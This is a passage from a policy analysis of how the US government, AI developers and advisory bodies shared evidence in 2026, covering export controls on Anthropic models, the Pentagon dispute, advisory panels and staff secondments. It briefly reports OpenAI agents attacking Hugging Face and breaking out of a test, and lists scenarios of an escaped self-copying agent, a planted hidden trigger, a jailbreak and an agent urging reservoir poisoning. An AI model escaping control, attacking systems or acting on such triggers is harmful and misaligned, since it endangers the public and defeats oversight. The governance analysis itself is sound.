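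European governments had no part in the decision but lost access because of it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The order also covered foreign safety institutes. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic would have had to obtain an American licence before UK AISI could check whether Amazon's finding was serious.

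### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses a model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main line of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic believed that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

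Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft contracts for three months. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company, called its concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, these threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

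Anthropic refused. On 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Michael's four-page memorandum explaining the risk is dated 2 March, three days later. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

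Unlike the officials who dealt with Fable, the Pentagon had a detailed procedure to follow. The law required Hegseth to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The department's regulations also called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. The department later conceded that it had made procedural errors, and the court found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures it had considered. An obvious one was to move to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do.

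The Pentagon could also check its technical fears. Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" and said Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic can't reach or alter a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

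### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had punished it for criticising the government, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

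On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the ruling. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

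The rulings on the definition are compatible because the two laws use different words. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, since Lin found retaliation, whereas the appeals court rejected that claim and thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. The court cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to a Reuters report in the New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

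As a result, one of the two designations still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

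### Distrust, missing procedure or a real disagreement?

Distrust of Anthropic clearly affected both disputes. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and the US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of it. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in the first week of June, days before Fable's release. But the government was also discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos, which the NSA was using. Officials who thought the company might sabotage its own software would have had little reason to do either.

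OpenAI's case is the best check on whether distrust was the main cause, because the company had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did. Two weeks after the export order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit the week before the request.

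| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before release | Several notices of the launch, and joint testing | A month of previews and meetings |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | A legal order, after a 90-minute deadline | A request |
| Which customers had access | None for two weeks, then about 100 organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 companies that the government had approved |

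Officials also restricted OpenAI, which they would have had no reason to do if they had simply wanted to punish Anthropic. A source told Axios that they stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Even a company on good terms with the White House couldn't predict what officials would ask for, as one would expect if the main problem was missing procedure. The testing framework promised in the June executive order wasn't due until August.

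Still, the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Distrust may explain part of the difference, but timing may too. Delaying a launch doesn't cut off any customers, but limiting access afterward takes a product away from people who already use it, and Anthropic had refused to do that voluntarily.

The disagreement about risk in June was real but seems to have been fairly small. After reviewing the evidence together for two weeks, Anthropic, Amazon and the government settled on a better filter and more testing. This suggests they could have resolved much of the disagreement before the shutdown if they had reviewed Amazon's report together on 11 June.

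The Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic was more fundamental. It was over authority, so three months of detailed emails made both positions clear without bringing them together. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, makes the best case for the Pentagon. It argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why contractors had to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Distrust, or a wish to punish, explains that step better.

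### How far one company's case applies to others

Part of Anthropic's experience probably applies to any American developer with a model as capable as Mythos. An official told Axios that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, and GPT-5.6 did. The long political feud, the quarrel over who could use Mythos and the public insults are particular to Anthropic. Anthropic was also the first developer with such a model, so officials had no precedent for handling it.

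OpenAI's case is also weaker evidence because it wasn't independent of Anthropic's. OpenAI said it limited its preview at the government's request, and it objected to making the arrangement a "long-term default". It had been working with the administration on the release since before the export order, but by launch it had seen Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. A company that cooperates after hearing that may be acting out of fear, and officials can't easily tell whether it would also volunteer bad news.

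The June order may also have made people outside the developers more cautious. An engineer at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, whose product it helped to shut down, and it isn't clear whether Jassy expected that result. The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may decide to tell only the partner.

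## Can advisory bodies bring the three groups together?

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House through a chance remark, partly because developers, researchers and officials had no regular place to compare evidence. An advisory body could provide one. Several already work on AI. The ones that clearly changed something were writing for a particular law or decision, while those that advised on AI in general have had much less visible effect.

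### Four ways to organise advice

A standing committee meets for years and advises on anything within its subject, usually with members from companies, universities and civil society. A scientific panel is a group of experts who serve as individuals and assess evidence. In an open drafting process, many parties comment on successive drafts of a document while a few chairs decide what goes in. In a private expert dialogue, often called "track II" diplomacy, participants may have close contacts in government but don't speak for it.

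| Body | Who chooses the members | What they may see | Must the government respond? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Advisory Committee (standing committee) | The Commerce Department | Public evidence and expert briefings | Only to Congress | Congress, though a president can ignore it |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Developers' documents, if the EU AI Office agrees | Yes, it must process alerts within two weeks | EU legislators, because the AI Act requires a panel |
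| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing research | No | The General Assembly |
| EU code of practice (open drafting) | The AI Office chose the chairs, and interested parties applied to join | Drafts and other parties' arguments | Yes, the Commission had to assess the finished code | It ended when the chairs finished the text |
| Private expert dialogue | The organisers | Whatever participants choose to share | No | The organisers or their funders |

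### American committees, open meetings and sudden endings

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) during Trump's first term. The Commerce Department appointed 27 people as its first members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The committee's remit includes the state of the science, jobs, legal rights and the government's research budget. In its first annual report, NAIAC (2024) proposed 14 objectives and 24 actions to the White House, and it had held its 22nd meeting by September 2024.

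On 28 January 2025, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) approved recommendations in ten areas for the new administration. One purpose was to start a dialogue with the administration's AI leadership, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). It is hard to identify a decision that NAIAC's many recommendations changed, and it is unclear whether the committee is still active.

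The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had much more prominent members. The department formed it in April 2024 with 22 people, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders and academics. That November the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board, for using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. On 20 January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, which ended the board after nine months.

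The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most American advisory committees. They must normally announce meetings at least 15 days ahead and let the public attend, and they expire after two years unless the government renews them, as The Fulcrum explains. Agencies can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, but they must justify doing so. A developer is unlikely to describe an unreleased model's weaknesses at an open meeting. The notice period is also too long for an emergency like the one over Fable 5, which the government restricted three days after its release.

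Openness also lets outsiders see who is advising the government and what they recommend. The Homeland Security secretary can exempt the department's committees from the 1972 law. Members of exempt committees can speak more frankly, but outsiders have a harder time noticing undue influence.

New governments can also dismiss their predecessors' advisers. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) cites a *Nature* analysis that counted more than 100 science-focused committees terminated under the second Trump administration. The White House said these committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". That may be true of some, but a committee on long COVID lost its members before its first meeting. Another began studying the responsible use of AI in government around October 2024, and its members received a termination email the following February.

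Being established by Congress may not protect a body's members from dismissal by a president. The National Science Board has helped run the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, since the 1950s. Its 24 members serve six-year terms, longer than a president's. *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that members received an email on 24 April 2026 ending their positions "effective immediately". AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reported that Trump had apparently dismissed the entire board, though the White House had not formally announced the firings. The board isn't a typical advisory committee, because it sets policy as well as giving advice. But a president willing to dismiss all its members would probably be willing to do the same to a newer committee on AI.

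Dismissal matters because advisers are most useful when they can disagree. Juan Meza, a mathematician, told Michigan Public about a committee that advised the Energy Department against an investment in supercomputers. The department's leaders reluctantly agreed. Meza thought the members were able to say no because they were independent.

### The EU panel's right to an answer

The European Commission appointed its scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The 60 experts serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. During their terms, they can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule doesn't exclude people who used to work for developers, and one member, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI.

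Unlike most advisers, members can try to get confidential evidence. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. The member leading a task wins the support of at least a third of the panel, which is 20 people if all 60 seats are filled.
2. That member shows that the task is impossible without the information and that the request asks for no more than necessary.
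3. The AI Office decides whether the request is proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from receiving a complete request.
4. If the Office agrees, the Commission can demand the information from the developer.
5. Only the lead member and up to two colleagues see it, after explaining how they will keep it safe.

This protects companies' secrets well, but the other 57 experts have to rely on the judgement of three. The AI Office can also refuse at several points, so the panel can't independently investigate a developer that the Office prefers to leave alone.

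The panel can put more pressure on the Office by issuing a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model's risks. This takes a majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, though the period doesn't start until it has all the information it considers necessary. Experts can prepare an alert without being asked, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office has requested, so 31 members may have to agree on unpaid work while an incident is still unfolding.

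It is too early to know how much influence the panel will have. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission. About a week later, Constantin reported that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. The Commission hasn't said whether the meeting and the questioning were connected. The experts first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

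Companies sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, with civil society and academia. On 16 November its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office briefed the Forum on enforcement and recent incidents, and the scientific panel's chair and vice-chair took part. Companies can therefore make their case to the Office and the panel's leaders, but they have no vote on whether to issue an alert.

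### Two groups that wrote for a law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes practical ways for developers to meet duties that the AI Act sets out in broad terms. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair the work and write the text. From September 2024, nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on drafts. The experts published three drafts and finished the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

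Developers had an advantage because they could discuss the drafts with the chairs in separate workshops. A process with 1,000 participants also favours organisations that can pay staff to read each draft and respond quickly. But the companies didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of the code, which is now in use.

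California's expert group was much smaller. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked leading academics to help the state find a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and finished it in June. It recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

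The group's influence is unusually easy to trace. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025, its safety provisions mainly protected whistleblowers. After the report came out, he added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed the bill that September. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) also note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the law's reporting provisions draw on the state's report. Wiener had already proposed tougher rules in SB 1047, so he didn't need the group to suggest regulation. The report probably helped more by showing which rules Newsom, who had vetoed that earlier bill, might accept.

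California Governor Gavin Newsom wanted advice he could use, and State Senator Scott Wiener wanted a bill Newsom would sign. It was never as clear who would use the ten priorities of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC).

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has tried something similar worldwide. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), panel members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise existing research without prescribing policy, and they don't cover military uses of AI.

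In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel can do its work without American approval. But because most frontier developers are American, the US government is best placed to make them share evidence, and the panel has little prospect of influencing it.

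The panel also had to invent its own working methods. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The UN's climate panel has elaborate procedures, including government approval of its summaries, but takes six or seven years to complete each assessment. The AI panel published a preliminary report in less than five months. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence.

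Critics doubted that the panel was independent enough. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found no published declarations of members' interests. The panel's report named its donors, three governments and a private fund, but not the amounts they gave. The critics stressed that these gaps weren't evidence of capture. Their most serious criticism was that the panel relied heavily on developers' test results for its claims about what AI can do, even though it had warned that developers often assess their own models.

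More than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In consultations beforehand, governments were the only group whose top priority was the skills and infrastructure that countries need to use AI, while most other groups put safety first.

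The meeting produced a chairs' summary but no binding decisions. At a later discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants credited the panel's report with widening the UN's attention from skills and infrastructure to safety. Others found the Dialogue too abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session its current mandate guarantees. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly can reconsider both bodies before then.

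### Private conversations between experts

Private dialogues avoid many of these formalities. Organisers can invite people whose governments hardly speak to each other, and nobody has to defend an official position. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, studied how American and Chinese experts could use such meetings to discuss catastrophic risks. They recommend keeping each speaker's comments anonymous outside the meeting, splitting into small groups when the main discussion stalls, and perhaps publishing a joint statement afterwards. They think similar networks of experts helped with nuclear arms control.

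Some participants may be less independent of their governments than others. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese experts to have closer government ties, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash meetings on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Sharing technical details could also spread methods for building more powerful models, so the guide suggests discussing only concepts. That makes it easier for a company to let its staff attend, but it excludes much of the evidence that safety researchers lack.

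The influence of a private dialogue is hard to demonstrate because what participants learned stays secret. In July 2026, Tanner and colleagues published a summary of their discussion without saying who said what. Participants complained that outsiders could see little of how developers manage risks internally, and suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators. The suggestion is sensible, but readers can't tell whether it came from someone able to carry it out. The discussion took place under the auspices of Brookings, a think tank whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings says donations don't influence its findings.

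### The capture objection

Companies can gain access to officials through a committee that provides those officials with expert advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology companies that supply officials with expertise have a stake in the answers to the questions officials ask.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. It draws on 17 interviews about American AI policy, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, from January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe, but none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The last column here applies their results to advisory bodies.

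| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | How it could affect an advisory body |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer members towards some risks and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet members or officials privately |
| Academic capture | 10 | Academic members depend on companies for money or computing |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what evidence members see |
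| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Friendly coverage favours some experts over others |

These numbers show in how many interviews people identified a channel as important, not how often companies succeeded in using it. The sample wasn't random, and the prepared list may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, whereas older theories of capture usually concern established companies that seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

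Wei and colleagues discuss advisory bodies only briefly in their study. In a footnote, they warn that too many industry members on an advisory council could enable capture, citing an interview with a European researcher and a 2024 Department of Homeland Security document. Elsewhere, they mention appointed advisory boards as a possible safeguard against capture. A board could have either effect, depending on who sits on it and who can see its work.

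A larger and more alarming study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing laws. This suggests that companies try to influence policy in many ways. But Wei and colleagues call something capture only if it produces a worse policy, and the study doesn't establish how often that happened.

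### Would advisers know enough without companies?

Defenders of company membership reply that a committee without company members would be ignorant. Hilary Babcock, who served on a disbanded committee on hospital infections, described a similar problem in medicine. She told Michigan Public that officials know the research literature but don't work in hospitals, so they can't easily tell how guidance will work in practice. Developers' staff have practical knowledge of AI, as hospital staff do of medicine. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and useful.

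Excluding companies from an advisory body wouldn't remove self-interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of many other groups, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media, which could also try to influence a regulator. Professors on a panel may want more research grants, and some may hope to work for a developer.

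The cases give this defence only limited support, because a company employee on a committee doesn't necessarily bring the company's evidence. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The panel still relied largely on developers' published results. Members who serve in a personal capacity probably can't reveal their employers' secrets, so their membership creates a conflict of interest without giving the public much inside knowledge. The Homeland Security board included several of the industry's most powerful executives, and it mainly produced voluntary guidance.

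The EU's scientific panel excludes developers' current employees but can ask the AI Office to obtain developers' documents. Companies make their arguments in a separate body, the Advisory Forum. This arrangement could make the panel better informed than a committee of executives, but only if the AI Office agrees to requests that developers dislike.

The capture objection also doesn't fit some of the cases. If company participation always weakened the result, every developer should have found the EU code easy to accept, but Meta rejected it. California's group fits the objection better, since academics led it and its work contributed to binding rules, although Li had recently co-founded an AI company. How much control companies have over the final text seems to matter more than whether they take part.

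### What the successful cases share

California's expert group and the EU code have the best claims to success, since both changed rules that developers now have to consider. They share four features:

- **A specific task.** Each group worked on a document that someone in government needed.
- **Independent authors.** Companies could comment, but people chosen for their expertise wrote the text.
- **Published drafts.** Critics could object while there was still time to change something, and could later compare the versions.
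- **A short life.** Both groups finished within a year, so they didn't need the support of the next government.

Both groups turned arguments and published research into usable rules, but neither had the power to obtain confidential evidence of what a developer's next model could do. The EU panel has a procedure for that, which would be worth copying if it works. A short-lived group also can't respond to later events. California's experts finished a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and their group no longer existed to say whether the attack should change their advice.

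## Can secondments and staff exchanges close the gap?

An expert on secondment (a fixed-term posting from another organisation) could be in a government office when the next incident happens, unlike an advisory group that has finished its work. Secondments help a government judge information more than obtain it. Someone from a developer can tell officials which test results to distrust and what to ask for next, but trade secret law and employment contracts usually stop them from sharing their employer's secrets.

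### The main routes and their rules

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profit groups and federally funded research centres. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for this and similar routes. It is a proposal for emergencies that the Institute for Law & AI helped to write.

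| Route | Who pays | How long | What the person may work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA posting | The agency, the home institution or both | Two years, extendable to four | Most things, including leading projects, but not supervising federal staff |
| Expert or consultant appointment | The agency (up to about $163,000 a year in 2025), or the usual employer if the expert waives government pay | No limit for occasional work | Nothing that the agency's regular staff already do |
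| Industry exchange under "Schedule A" hiring rules | The agency | Up to four years | Whatever the agency's programme specifies |
| Congressional fellowship | Usually an outside sponsor | Usually a year | Hearings, briefings and draft bills, as the office chooses |
| US Tech Force | The agency | One to two years | Technical jobs |
| Army Detachment 201 | The Army, for reserve duty | About 120 hours a year | Advice on technology, except where it involves the person's company |
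| UK secondment | Whoever the two organisations agree should pay | As they agree | As they agree |

For-profit companies can't lend staff under the IPA, and that includes public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The non-profit testing group METR probably can. An academic on an IPA posting at CAISI might be able to test unreleased models that universities never see, but perhaps couldn't publish the results.

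A developer's employee could advise CAISI as an unpaid expert while keeping a company salary. But unpaid experts are not allowed to duplicate the work of CAISI's staff, who already test models. That could rule out testing, the most useful thing the employee could do. The Pentagon has a separate exchange scheme with private companies, which Mahmood wants Congress to extend to AI jobs across the government.

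The Tech Force is the largest new programme. The federal personnel office planned cohorts of 1,000, with teams of 30 to 40 at most large agencies. By mid-November 2026 the programme had about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, who runs the personnel office, said the programme was "going really well". He also plans tracks for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The Pentagon has run its own recruitment drive within the programme, called War Force, since June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

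One Tech Force team would more than double CAISI's staff, but CAISI would have to pay for it. Mahmood suggests that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of the salaries of 1,000 fellows, which implies a salary of about $150,000 each. At that salary, a team of 35 would cost more than $5 million a year, over half of CAISI's budget. The programme also recruits mainly young engineers, and few of them are likely to have worked on a frontier model.

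In June 2025 the Army instead recruited senior people, making four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. Each serves 120 hours a year, so together the four provide about a quarter of one full-time job. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* calls the scheme well intentioned but too small for the wider force.

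Britain has also used secondments and fellowships. In 2025 the government announced that a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute would pay for AI engineers to spend a year building open-source tools for public services. UK AISI relies more on ordinary hiring, which avoids having testers who are due back at a developer in twelve months. But recruits from companies have to give up their old jobs to go on the government's payroll.

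### How much work fits into a year?

A one-year posting yields much less than a year of useful work. Suppose a university researcher joins a government testing office under the IPA, in a job that requires a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. Arranging the posting has already taken three to six months, the average according to the Institute for Law & AI. The clearance takes at least six months and often a year or more.

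The example makes four assumptions:

- The office applies for the clearance on the researcher's first day, and it arrives after exactly six months.
- Until then, the researcher can do only half of the job.
- The researcher has to stay out of a fifth of the work because of a conflict of interest, such as a company that funds their laboratory. This is called recusal.
- Induction takes the first month, and handing over to a successor takes half of the last.

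| Month | What happens | Useful work, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts, equipment and compulsory training | 0 |
| 2–6 | Unclassified work only, less recusal | 2.0 (0.4 each month) |
| 7–11 | Full access, less recusal | 4.0 (0.8 each month) |
| 12 | Half the month goes on handover | 0.4 |
| Total | | 6.4 |

If the clearance took the whole year, the total would fall to 4.2 months. The same assumptions show what each change to the rules would add:

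| Change | Useful months per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut induction to two weeks | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Abolish recusal | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Extend the posting to two years | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Finish the clearance before the posting starts | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Clear in advance and extend to two years | 9.0 | 2.6 |

For this researcher, clearing people in advance would help more than scrapping the conflict rules, and it wouldn't weaken any safeguard. The two-year extension is easier still, because the IPA already allows it. The university is more likely to be the obstacle, because it has to do without the researcher for longer.

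The answer changes for someone on loan from a frontier developer, who may have to avoid working on their employer's models and perhaps its rivals' too, since a harsh finding about a competitor would benefit their employer. If recusal covered half of the job, the year would yield 4 useful months. Advance clearance would raise that to about 5.3, but cutting recusal to a fifth of the job would raise it to 6.4. An office could cut recusal without changing any law by assigning work that doesn't favour any company, such as building testing software.

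### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. One added that some senior White House figures hadn't heard about the choice in advance.

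The Commerce Department described it differently. That Thursday, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had selected another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership and didn't mention Anthropic.

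The two versions can agree on the timing, since a new official's first week is mostly onboarding, but they differ on the reason. The Post's account is probably closer to the truth, because it explains what had changed since the department picked Burns, which the department never did, and it fits the administration's hostility to Anthropic at the time. However, no official has confirmed it on the record.

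Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, only to be "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". If Ball is right about the stock, Burns had already done what conflict-of-interest rules require of people with shares in a developer, but divestment can't change where someone used to work.

The case will probably make recruitment harder. A researcher at a developer now has to consider that they might sell their shares, resign, and lose the new job within a week over something already on their CV. The White House could have avoided most of the damage by objecting before Burns started. It didn't gain much stability either, since Fall soon left too.

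### Borrowing experts in an emergency

Ordinary secondments are too slow for a crisis. The controls that Commerce placed on Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 lasted 18 days. If the government had started a three-month appointment process on the day of the order, the expert would have arrived in September.

O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a way to prepare for this the year before. They describe seven crises that they consider plausible within two to five years:

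- A company's model pieces together secret facts about American spy satellites from public information.
- A military warning system issues alerts based on bad data and bypasses the human analysts who are supposed to check them.
- A hostile state plants a hidden trigger in an AI system that defends the power grid.
- An intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
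- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design.
- Someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

These are illustrations, and the report doesn't claim they are equally likely. The escaped agent looks less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026, although they belonged to a company and there is no sign that they spread as the scenario describes.

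In each scenario, the government would need people who can analyse a misbehaving model in depth, and most of them work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners identify several obstacles to borrowing them. Some are familiar, such as slow clearances, nationality rules and recruiters who can't recognise a good candidate. People are also even less willing to sell their shares for a few weeks of service than for a permanent job. Strict rules on past drug use deter other candidates, and several agencies could compete for the same few people.

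Employers may also refuse to lend their staff. Either side can end an IPA posting at any time, and a laboratory is most likely to want its security experts back during an AI emergency.

The main proposal is a national reserve of AI experts. Members would keep their normal jobs, get their clearances in advance, and train with federal agencies perhaps twice a year. They would serve as "special government employees", a status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. They could keep their usual salaries under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. Mahmood proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, starting with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon.

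The other proposals are less ambitious. Agencies could list the AI experts they already employ, sign contracts in advance with firms that supply experts at short notice, speed up clearances and train their recruiters. Congress could create a special hiring power for AI emergencies or open the IPA to companies. The report argues that only the reserve might be enough by itself.

Advance contracts look like the easiest place to start. Once a framework contract exists, an agency can place an order within weeks, and contractors' staff don't face the same personal conflict rules as federal employees. But federal guidance requires an agency to have staff who can evaluate a contractor's work, so a reserve of outsiders can't replace staff like those at CAISI.

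A reserve also can't fully solve the problem of conflicts of interest, because the people who know most about a failing model usually work for the company that built it. Even special government employees commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a government matter that would directly affect their employer's finances, unless they get a waiver. During the Hugging Face attack, for example, a reservist from OpenAI would probably have been the least eligible person to investigate, despite being the best informed one available. The government could still question such people as witnesses or as technical contacts for their company, which doesn't require a secondment.

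### Divided loyalty and the safeguards

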